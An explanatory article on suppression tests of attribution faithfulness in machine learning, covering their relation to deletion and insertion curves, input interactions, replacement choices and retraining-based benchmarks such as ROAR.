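# Suppression tests of explanation faithfulness: how they can be gamed and how they relate to deletion and insertion metrics

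## What does a suppression test check?

An attribution is a list of scores that estimate how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to one output. The inputs may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text, or components inside the model. There are dozens of methods for computing these scores, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone choosing between methods therefore needs a way to check an attribution against the model.

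One family of checks removes inputs and runs the model again. A suppression test belongs to this family: it removes the inputs with the lowest scores and measures how much of the original output survives. The name is not standard. Much the same procedure appears in the literature as least-relevant-first removal, negative perturbation, preservation, sufficiency and average drop. (A "suppressor variable" in statistics is something else, a predictor that improves a regression by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor.)

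### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the film review "slow start, superb ending" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An attribution for that output might give "superb" a score of 0.55, "ending" 0.10, "start" 0.02 and "slow" −0.20. The negative score means that "slow" counts as evidence against the output.

For an image, the scores form a heatmap. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows a handwritten 3 with three heatmaps. One is random. Another highlights the whole digit evenly, which looks tidy but doesn't show why the image is a 3 and not an 8 or a 9. The third highlights the middle horizontal bar and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke.

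A person might well prefer the heatmap that covers the digit, and that preference concerns plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They call conflating the two dangerous, since an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

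An explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still disagree with human judgement. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a faithful heatmap highlights the road, but it scores poorly when compared with a human-drawn box around the car. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, report a similar mismatch in text. Their benchmark consists of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer. On its film reviews, attention weights (the weights with which a network combines its words) agreed with the human marks better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the text. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared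 with 0.129 for attention weights.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition than most. It requires that an explanation's scores predict the effects of interventions on the model within a stated tolerance, and that the interventions be of a kind covered by the model's training. A suppression test checks only one prediction under the first condition, that the low-ranked inputs together make little difference.

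### The tests in one notation

Let f(x) be the model's score for the output under study, usually the probability of the class it predicted. The input x has n parts. A replacement input b, of the same shape, supplies a neutral value for each part, such as a black pixel, a blurred patch or a mask token. Sorting the attribution scores from highest to lowest gives a ranking of the n inputs. Two functions then cover everything that follows:

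- K(m) is the model's score when only the top m inputs keep their values and the other n − m take theirs from b.
- D(k) is the model's score when the top k inputs take their values from b and the other n − k keep theirs.

At the extremes, K(n) and D(0) both equal f(x), while K(0) and D(n) both equal f(b).

The suppression test runs as follows.

1. Rank the inputs by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the j lowest-ranked inputs with their values from b.
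3. Run the model on the result, which gives K(n − j).
4. Compare K(n − j) with f(x). The closer they are, the better the explanation does.

The keep budget is the number of inputs left in place, n − j. The result depends only on which inputs are kept, not on how they rank among themselves or on the size of the scores.

The deletion procedure starts from the full input and replaces the highest-ranked inputs first, recording D(0) through D(n). A faithful ranking should make this curve fall fast, so a small area under the curve (AUC) counts as good. The insertion procedure starts from b and restores the highest-ranked inputs first, recording K(0) through K(n). A faithful ranking should make this curve rise fast, so a large AUC counts as good. If it uses the same b, a suppression test measures one point on the insertion curve.

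For the film review, with invented but reasonable model scores and a blank in place of each missing word, the curves might look like this:

| Top-ranked words kept (K) or removed (D) | K | Words the model receives for K | D | Words the model receives for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none | 0.90 | slow start, superb ending |
| 1 | 0.88 | superb | 0.15 | slow start, ending |
| 2 | 0.93 | superb ending | 0.12 | slow start |
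| 3 | 0.92 | start, superb ending | 0.10 | slow |
| 4 | 0.90 | slow start, superb ending | 0.50 | none |

Suppressing the three lowest-ranked words reduces the score from 0.90 to 0.88, so the attribution passes comfortably. Suppressing only two raises it from 0.90 to 0.93, because "slow" was lowering the score.

That detail makes "lowest" ambiguous, and researchers use the word in two ways. If they rank by signed score, the lowest inputs are those that count against the output, and removing them can raise the output's score. To find the inputs that had no effect, they have to rank by absolute value, and then "start" is removed first and "slow" near the end.

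Sufficiency and comprehensiveness restate the same measurements as losses. In the form that DeYoung and colleagues gave them:

- sufficiency = f(x) − K(m), the loss when only the selected inputs remain. Lower is better.
- comprehensiveness = f(x) − D(m), the loss when the selected inputs are gone. Higher is better.

Selecting the single word "superb" gives a sufficiency of 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75. Some papers flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes it easy to misread a results table. Negative values are valid and fairly common. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME had an average sufficiency of −0.154, so the classifier was, on average, more confident given LIME's selected words than given the whole passage.

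The tester still has to choose m. For explanations that come as scores, DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average number of words that human annotators had marked in the dataset. They also proposed averaging the results over several values of m, set to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and their published figures for attention and LIME use this average. They deleted words without replacing them, so the shortened text serves as the input with replacements.

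### Where the tests came from

Both removal orders have been used from the start. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced a method (LRP) that passes a network's output score backwards layer by layer until every pixel has a share of it. To check the shares, they flipped black pixels to white and white pixels to black in images of handwritten digits. On 1,011 threes and 983 fours, flipping the highest-scored pixels first made the prediction of the correct digit drop sharply, while starting with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero made it fall very slowly. The second experiment is effectively a suppression test that ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores.

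They also flipped only high-scored pixels outside the digit, and the prediction still fell fast. Flipping the highest-scored pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. The blank space in the 3 therefore affects the classifier's prediction, so they chose not to grade heatmaps by their overlap with the object.

Samek and colleagues extended the procedure from black-and-white digits to colour photographs. They replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise, most relevant first, and averaged the fall in score over the steps. The main comparison used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and stopped after 100 regions, about 16% of the image. They used the reverse order, least relevant first, only in an appendix, where they expected the score to stay close to its original value for a long time and collapse near the end. They wanted to compare ways of removing information there, such as noise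 and blur, and observed that the gap between the curves for the two orders reflects the heatmap, the classifier and the removal method together, a difficulty that remains today.

Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, compared three orders of removal on small colour images: highest score first, random, and lowest score first. They reasoned that if the scores are good, highest-first removal should give the fastest decline and lowest-first removal the slowest. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied the idea to newsgroup posts by deleting words from most to least relevant or in reverse.

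The names "deletion" and "insertion" come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who wanted a score that did not depend on human annotation. Their replacement input was a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. The term "preservation" is used in related work that searches for the smallest region needed to maintain a prediction. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) distinguishes this region from the smallest one whose alteration changes the prediction. Finding the first region means searching for high K on a small budget, and finding the second means searching for low D.

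Most of these papers treated highest-first removal as the main test. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argued for removing the least salient pixels first. They worried that blacking out pixels in a photograph creates sharp edges, which can change the output by themselves. When they removed the pixels that several attribution methods ranked most salient in ImageNet photographs, the output of a standard image classifier changed about as much as it did under random removal. Random removal scatters many small artefacts over the image, and these easily confuse the network. A large change in output could therefore mean that a method had found the important pixels, or only that the pixels it ranked highest were scattered.

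When the least salient pixels are removed first, a method does well by causing little change in the output, so creating artefacts doesn't improve its score. Srinivas and Fleuret measured the absolute fractional change in the output, |f(x) − K(n − j)| / |f(x)|, which penalises a rise as much as a fall, and used random removal as a baseline. They claimed only that the new order "partially decouples" artefacts from importance, which seems right, since removal still leaves black pixels in the image. Their own method, FullGrad, caused the least change. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) adopted the same order for the same reason, and again the proposed method came out best. This is not very surprising, because that method prunes whatever contributes least to the output, and the test measures how well a method identifies exactly that.

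Highest-first removal is older and still more common. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies deletion to language-model prompts, replacing whole sentences in descending order of attribution and tracking the probability of the original answer. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) calls deletion and insertion the standard protocol. It plots the size of the change in the forecast instead of a class score, so its deletion curve should rise and its insertion curve should fall. Lowest-first removal is also used. For example, the "negative perturbation" test in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) fills the least salient parts of each driving image with that image's mean colour.

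### Why an input might be dispensable

A suppression test removes the inputs that an attribution ranks lowest and checks whether the model's output stays about the same. If the attribution is faithful, it should, because those inputs had little effect. But the output can also stay the same for other reasons, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

Redundancy is one such reason. Lim and colleagues describe an image with two dogs that a classifier labels "dog". An explanation that covers only one dog may be enough to keep the label, so it can pass a suppression test while giving no credit to the other dog, which would have supported the same label on its own. A milder version affects almost every image. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, a bicycle stays recognisable if any single pixel is removed, but not if all the pixels of a wheel are. When j is small, suppressing nearly any choice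 of inputs will therefore have little effect on the output. The replacement values may also affect the output themselves if they produce an input unlike anything in the training data.

Or the model may hardly depend on the input. DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On film reviews, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.330 on average when only randomly chosen words were kept, against 0.093 for LIME's choice, so the choice of words clearly mattered. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, attention weights did worse than chance, with a loss of 0.583 against 0.487. On BoolQ, where the classifier was poor at the task, keeping random words lowered its confidence by only 0.005. That is close to a perfect sufficiency score and better than the scores for attention (0.022) and gradients (0.031), even though the random rankings contained no information about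 the model.

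## How is the suppression test related to deletion and insertion curves?

If a tester suppresses more and more inputs, starting with the lowest-ranked, and plots the model's output, the result is the insertion curve in reverse. Deletion also suppresses inputs, but starts with the highest-ranked. A good result on either test implies a good result on the other if each input contributes to the output independently of the rest. When inputs interact, as they do in almost any neural network, an attribution can do perfectly on one test and as badly as possible on the other.

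### Three identities

As before, K(m) is the model's score with only the top m of n inputs kept, and D(k) is its score with the top k replaced by their values from b.

A suppression test that replaces the j lowest-ranked inputs measures K(n − j). Repeating the test for j = 0, 1, 2, …, n gives K(n), K(n − 1), K(n − 2), …, K(0), which are the points of the insertion curve in reverse order. Flipping a curve from left to right doesn't change the area under it, so suppression and insertion have the same AUC if they use the same b. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) note in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the area is the same whether the tester moves from the input to the replacement or back. Reporting both "least relevant first" and "insertion" with the same replacement therefore reports one result twice.

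Deletion replaces the top k inputs. In the reversed ranking those are the bottom k, so replacing them is suppression:

D(k) under a ranking = K(n − k) under the reversed ranking.

The deletion AUC of a ranking is therefore the insertion AUC of its reverse, so a low deletion AUC means that the reversed ranking would do badly in a suppression test. Random rankings also have the same insertion and deletion AUC on average, because every ranking is as likely as its reverse. Hama and colleagues prove this for any model, with or without interactions.

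The last identity holds only for additive models, in which the output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each input. Take two copies of the input. In one, keep the top m inputs and replace the others. In the other, replace the top m and keep the others. Every input now appears once with its own value and once with its replacement value, so the two scores have the same total as the scores for the full input and the full replacement:

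K(m) + D(m) = f(x) + f(b).

For example, if an additive model has three inputs that contribute 5, 3 and 1, and replaced inputs contribute nothing, then K(1) is 5, D(1) is 4, and their sum is 9, which equals f(x). The sum is the same at every m, so insertion AUC and deletion AUC also have a constant sum. If one attribution method beats another by 0.1 on insertion, it also wins by 0.1 on deletion. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the same set of inputs add up to f(x) − f(b), so each determines the other, and running both tests wastes computing time.

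Logistic regression is a mild exception because it is additive in log-odds but not in probabilities, so the identity fails for probabilities. But converting log-odds to probabilities preserves the order of scores, so at any single m the same ranking still does better on both tests. Hama and colleagues show that for any increasing function of an additive model, sorting inputs by their true contributions gives the best possible insertion AUC.

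### Backups and partners

The film review from the previous section doesn't satisfy the additive identity. Keeping only "superb" gave a score of 0.88 and removing only "superb" gave 0.15, a total of 1.03. The full review and the blank one scored 0.90 and 0.50, a total of 1.40.

A smaller example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and the replacement value is 0. Only inputs 1 and 2 matter. Ranking A (1, 2, 3, 4) is correct. Ranking B (1, 3, 4, 2) puts input 2 behind the two inputs that the model ignores. The model computes either "1 or 2", which needs at least one of those inputs, or "1 and 2", which needs both. The AUCs below are the areas under straight lines joining the points, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

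| Model | Ranking | K(0) to K(4) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | D(0) to D(4) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 or 2 | B | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 |
| 1 and 2 | A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 2 | B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |

In the "or" model, input 2 is a backup for input 1. Ranking B puts the backup last, but this does not hurt its insertion result, because input 1 restores the output by itself. A suppression test with a keep budget of one, two or three inputs gives both rankings a perfect result. Deletion distinguishes them, because under ranking B the output does not drop until input 2 is removed.

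In the "and" model, inputs 1 and 2 are partners, so removing either one destroys the output. Deletion therefore gives ranking B the best possible score, even though B puts one of the partners last. Insertion separates the rankings because the output returns only when both partners are back. So the omissions that go undetected are backups in a suppression test and partners in a deletion test.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise the "or" case as an objection to highest-first removal. Whichever of the two inputs is removed first looks useless, because removing it changes nothing. In the example above, the best deletion AUC that any ranking can get is 0.375 on the "or" model, compared with 0.125 on a model that uses only input 1. A correct attribution therefore gets a worse deletion score when either input alone is enough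 for the model, which is a good reason not to compare raw deletion scores across images or models.

Hama and colleagues give the general rule. They divide the model's score into a part for each input alone and a part for each group of inputs, which is whatever the group adds beyond its members and its smaller subgroups. In the "or" model, each of the two inputs is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth −1, since together they produce 1 and not 2. In the "and" model, each is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 1. During insertion, a group's part enters the score when its last member returns. During deletion, it leaves when its first member goes. Writing Δ(u) for the part belonging to group u, and first(u) and last(u) for the positions of its highest- and lowest-ranked members, the sums of the scores along the two curves are:

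- insertion: the sum over all groups of (n − last(u) + 1) × Δ(u)
- deletion: the sum over all groups of first(u) × Δ(u)

The empty group's part is f(b), which counts n + 1 times in both sums. A group with a single input has the same first and last position, so whatever it adds to one sum it takes from the other. Only groups of two or more inputs can break the link between the tests. At any m, K(m) + D(m) differs from the additive value, f(x) + f(b), by exactly the parts of the groups with members on both sides of the cut. Backups raise the total above the additive value, and partners bring it below. For the film review, the total was 0.37 too low, so "superb" and the other words acted mainly as partners.

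In the "or" and "and" models, one of the two tests always produces a tie. The tests can directly contradict each other with only three inputs. Hama and colleagues describe a model in which the inputs are worth 3, 2 and 1 alone, and inputs 1 and 2 partly duplicate each other, so the pair has a negative part. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. If the negative part is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the ranking 1, 2, 3. The insertion scores sum to 11 for that ranking and 11.5 for 1, 3, 2, and Hama and colleagues use the case to show that a Shapley ranking needn't maximise insertion AUC. Deletion, where lower is better, favours the Shapley ranking, with a sum of 8.5 against 9.5. Input 2 adds less than input 3 when input 1 is present, as it is during insertion, but more when input 1 is gone, as it is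 during deletion.

### Opposite results for the same two explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove a broader result of this kind. They compare sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution scores predict and the actual change when someone perturbs the input, so lower is better. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and some input, the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

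Their proof is a single example with four inputs. The full input scores 20, and removing only input 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They consider three attributions and use the top two inputs from each to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Attribution scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
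|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The scores in the top row exactly match the effect of removing each input alone, but that attribution comes last on both of the other measures. Keeping only inputs 1 and 2, which look like the most important pair, leaves a score of 1 out of 20.

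The cause is again interaction between inputs. In an additive model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would sum to 20 in every row, because the score with all four inputs replaced is 0. Here they sum to 33, 28 and 33, so the inputs raise the score mainly in combination. Shanklin and colleagues chose a model in which restoring an input never lowers the score, so the disagreement doesn't depend on inputs that count against the output. Their example shows that these reversals are possible, but not how often trained models produce them.

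Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures testing different claims, not to measurement error. They group sufficiency and insertion AUC as tests of whether the selected inputs are enough to support the output, and comprehensiveness and highest-first removal as tests of whether the output depends on those inputs. They argue that the purpose of an explanation should decide which claim to test.

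Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, a lender may not leave out any principal reason. Suppose either of two factors would have led to refusal by itself. A notice that lists only one would pass a suppression test, because that factor is enough to produce the refusal. If the other factor also counts as a principal reason, the notice breaks the rule, and a deletion test would reveal the omission.

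### Why published scores don't obey the identities

The identities assume that both tests use the same replacement values and that the tester measures the whole curve. Published tests often do neither.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour in deletion because blurring small regions did little to fool the classifier, which could fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. They started insertion from a blurred image because pixels added to a plain background can form a sharp-edged shape, and the classifier may recognise an oval one as a balloon. Starting from a blur makes this less likely, and it raised the insertion scores of every method they tried. Both choices are sensible, but they give the two tests different endpoints, so the deletion AUC in their paper is no longer the insertion AUC of the reversed ranking.

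Hama and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement image can matter by changing only that image in a test with one photograph of an albatross, one image classifier and one heatmap.

| Replacement image | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.270 | 0.201 |
| White | 0.366 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.663 | 0.187 |
| Blurred | 0.981 | 0.740 |

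With black for deletion and a blur for insertion, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' convention, the heatmap scores 0.270 and 0.740, which looks respectable. It looks much worse when both tests use the same replacement. The deletion AUC of a ranking is then the insertion AUC of its reverse, so the 0.270 in the top row is also the insertion AUC of the reversed heatmap, and it beats the 0.201 that the original heatmap gets. In all four rows, whichever replacement is used, the reversed heatmap does better on both tests. A tester who mixes replacements wouldn't notice this problem. However, this is only one photograph, so it isn't enough to conclude much about the attribution method.

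The black row also shows that this classifier is far from additive. In an additive model, the two areas would sum to at least the albatross score for the full photograph, which was high. Here they sum to 0.471. The score evidently depends on the heatmap's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels being present together.

The other common departure is to measure only part of a curve. Many suppression tests use a single keep budget, and the choice of budget can determine the result. In the "and" model, rankings A and B both score 0 with a budget of one input, but with a budget of two, A gets a perfect score and B still scores 0. In the "or" model, A and B score the same at every budget.

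Different parts of the insertion curve also have different weaknesses. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, preferred deletion to insertion because the first few pixels inserted have a disproportionate effect on the insertion score. The score therefore depends heavily on images that are nearly all background and very unlike the original. A suppression test that removes only a tenth of the pixels measures the opposite end of the same curve. The images there are close to the original, but nearly any ranking does well on them, for the reason given in the previous section. So a method could do well on insertion AUC and unremarkably on a mild suppression test, or the reverse.

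### Do the two removal orders agree in practice?

Deletion and insertion sometimes rank attribution methods in the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet photographs, using two classifiers. On both classifiers, both metrics ranked RISE first, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and a method that slides a grey square over the image. On ResNet50, deletion AUC rose from 0.108 for RISE to 0.142 for the sliding square, while insertion AUC fell from 0.727 to 0.662. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only four methods, and Petsiuk and colleagues developed RISE themselves.

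Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) got nearly the opposite result in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For each of the 10,000 test images, they produced heatmaps with four attribution methods and with an edge detector, which ignores the network. They then replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time, starting from either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and recorded the average fall in the network's confidence. They did this once with the dataset's mean colour as the replacement and once with random colours.

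When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient × input (each pixel's value multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it) did best if the removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best if they were replaced with random colours. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, as in the suppression test, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst, with either replacement. The suppression test alone would therefore have favoured an edge detector over both gradient × input and SHAP.

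Backups and partners may have played some part in this, but Tomsett and colleagues identify two more ordinary causes. One is that an edge detector gives low scores to large patches of flat colour, and painting those patches with the mean colour removes little information. The other is the ambiguity of "lowest" described in the previous section. Gradient × input and SHAP produce negative scores, and the test removed the most negative pixels first, not the ones closest to zero. Both methods did worse than random removal on the full test set, but better on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. The network's confidence was above 99% on 59% of the images, and removing evidence against a prediction can barely raise a score that is already so close to 1.

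Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each test ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the test was 0.48, for highest-first removal of 100 pixels using the mean colour as the replacement, and this fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Lowest-first removal never scored above 0.28. So even a clear average difference between two methods is little help in predicting which will do better on the next image.

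They also report correlations across images between the results of the two removal orders, ranging from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. If the tests agreed about which heatmaps were good, the correlation should be negative, because both results are average falls in confidence, and a large fall is good in the highest-first test and bad in the lowest-first test. A more likely explanation for the positive values than agreement is that confidence falls easily for some images whichever pixels are removed. The results for frogs fit this explanation. Their heatmaps scored better than those of other classes with highest-first removal and worse with lowest-first removal, as one would expect if pictures of frogs were easy to disrupt.

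Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and presented their results as an illustration that these tests can be unreliable. Some later work has taken up the idea of checking the tests themselves. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of their reliability checks, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* starts from the same problem of conflicting rankings.

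### Why the removal order changes the winner

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give the best account so far of when each removal order is informative. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and built 40 versions of the removal test by combining two networks, five kinds of replacement and four ways of dividing an image, from 25 large regions to 5,000 small ones. In each version they ranked standard attribution methods and a random baseline. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the methods with highest-first removal and 23 with lowest-first. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could pick the version in which it won.

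One of their comparisons covers plain gradients (saliency), LRP, and integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a replacement image to the real one. The replacement is either content from a random training image or realistic content generated by a diffusion model.

| Replacement | Highest-ranked removed first | Lowest-ranked removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
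| Content from a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients drops from first to last if the tester changes only the removal order or only the replacement. Changing both restores the original result.

Blücher and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a method can beat a random ranking in each test. Let R be the average area under the curve when regions disappear in random order. As shown earlier, R is the same for both removal orders. In highest-first removal, a good method should get an area below R, and since the area can't be less than 0, it can beat random by at most R. In lowest-first removal, it should get an area above R, and since the area can't exceed 1, it can beat random by at most 1 − R.

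If the replacement is so disruptive that the network's confidence collapses whatever is removed, R might be 0.1. Highest-first removal then has a range of only 0.1 in which to separate the methods, while lowest-first removal has 0.9. If the replacement is so gentle that R is 0.8, highest-first removal has the larger range. Consistent with this, the typical gap between methods across the 40 versions had a correlation with R of 0.88 for highest-first removal and −0.92 for lowest-first removal. The versions agreed on a ranking when R was high with highest-first removal, but with lowest-first removal they agreed less completely, and did so best at middling values of R. When R was very low, the random ranking beat the established methods in both orders, which suggests that those versions weren't measuring anything useful.

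This explains much of the disagreement between removal orders without invoking backups and partners. Two tests can rank methods differently because the methods' scores can differ only slightly on one of them, so small accidents decide the order. This explanation also fits the finding that subtracting one area from the other, which cancels R, reduced the number of different rankings to 7.

In the experiments of Blücher and colleagues, the choice of replacement affected R more than the network or the number and shape of the regions did, and the diffusion model consistently gave the highest values. The network handles images filled in by the diffusion model most normally, but these are also the images on which a suppression test's lowest-first removal is least able to distinguish a good attribution from a random one. A cruder replacement separates the attribution methods more but gives the network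 images unlike those it learned from.

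## Does removing inputs test the explanation or the model's reaction to unnatural inputs?

If an image classifier changes its answer when most of a photograph is replaced with grey, the grey may cover information the classifier relied on, or the classifier may be reacting to an out-of-distribution input, a kind of picture absent from its training data. Removal tests normally attribute the whole change in output to lost information.

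An idealised test makes the problem precise. Take all the natural inputs that share the top m values with x, weight them by how common they are, and average the model's score over them. Call the result K*(m). It measures how far the kept values support the output, and the model only ever receives natural inputs. The sufficiency loss then splits into two parts:

f(x) − K(m) = [f(x) − K*(m)] + [K*(m) − K(m)]

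The first bracket is the effect of the missing information, and the second is the model's reaction to the replacement. The second can be negative because a replacement can add evidence for the output, for example when pixels on a plain background form the outline of a balloon. Nobody can compute K* exactly for photographs or text, so every remedy either approximates K* or changes the model to make the second bracket small.

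### Why a small keep budget makes the problem worse

The first few steps of deletion leave the input nearly natural, whereas a suppression test with a 10% keep budget replaces 90% of the input before its only measurement.

A replacement that disrupts the model makes an attribution look better on the deletion metric but can make a correct attribution fail a suppression test, as Srinivas and Fleuret's argument for removing the lowest-ranked inputs first implies. A failed suppression test at a small budget is therefore weak evidence against an attribution. Disruption is less likely to explain a pass, but the replacement may have happened to support the output.

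In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters when the same pixels are removed. They trained a network to 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ranked pixels with a smoothed version of integrated gradients. They replaced the removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, or with the output of a generative network trained to complete images. The last column shows the accuracy of new networks trained on the mean-colour images.

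| Pixels removed | Mean colour | Interpolation | Generative network | Mean colour, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 44.1% | 67.7% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Top 50% | 14.7% | 45.6% | 66.6% | 75.0% |
| Bottom 50% | 57.6% | 81.0% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Bottom 90% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 33.0% | 76.9% |

Painting the lowest-ranked half of the pixels in the mean colour lowers accuracy by 27 percentage points, which suggests that the attribution missed a lot. Filling the same pixels by interpolation lowers it by less than 4 points, which suggests that the attribution missed very little. The choice of fill also affects deletion when few pixels have been removed. Removing only the top 10% lowers accuracy by 40 points with the mean colour and 17 with interpolation. A generative network gives the most natural pictures when few pixels are missing, but it does worst when 90% are gone. Rong and colleagues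 found that it adds new details, such as different patterns on a dog's coat, and produces artefacts when few pixels remain.

In text, the size of the problem depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model: one fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, and the general instruction-following version. They altered the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest, and counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-following model, replacing tokens with a mask or "unknown" token made 93% to 99.8% of the sentences out-of-distribution, and erasing tokens made 20% to 81% so, depending on the attribution method. For the fine-tuned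 model, none of these changes made more than 2.3% of the sentences out-of-distribution.

The low figure for the fine-tuned model is somewhat ambiguous. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes language models less sensitive to unnatural style, so the model may simply have become worse at detecting unnatural inputs. But other evidence suggests that the replacements did little harm with this model. The rankings of attribution methods were similar across all the replacements for the fine-tuned model, but differed across most of them for the instruction-following one.

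### Retraining on masked data

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed training on masked inputs so that they are no longer outside the training distribution. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps.

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in every image with an uninformative value.
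3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for larger shares.

In Remove And Retrain, a faster fall in accuracy means the explanation scores better. The reverse version, Keep And Retrain, removes the lowest-ranked pixels, so it is a suppression test with retraining.

Hooker and colleagues tested retraining on artificial data in which they knew which inputs carried information. They removed inputs using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the completely wrong ranking would have scored well on an ordinary deletion test. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and they began removing informative ones.

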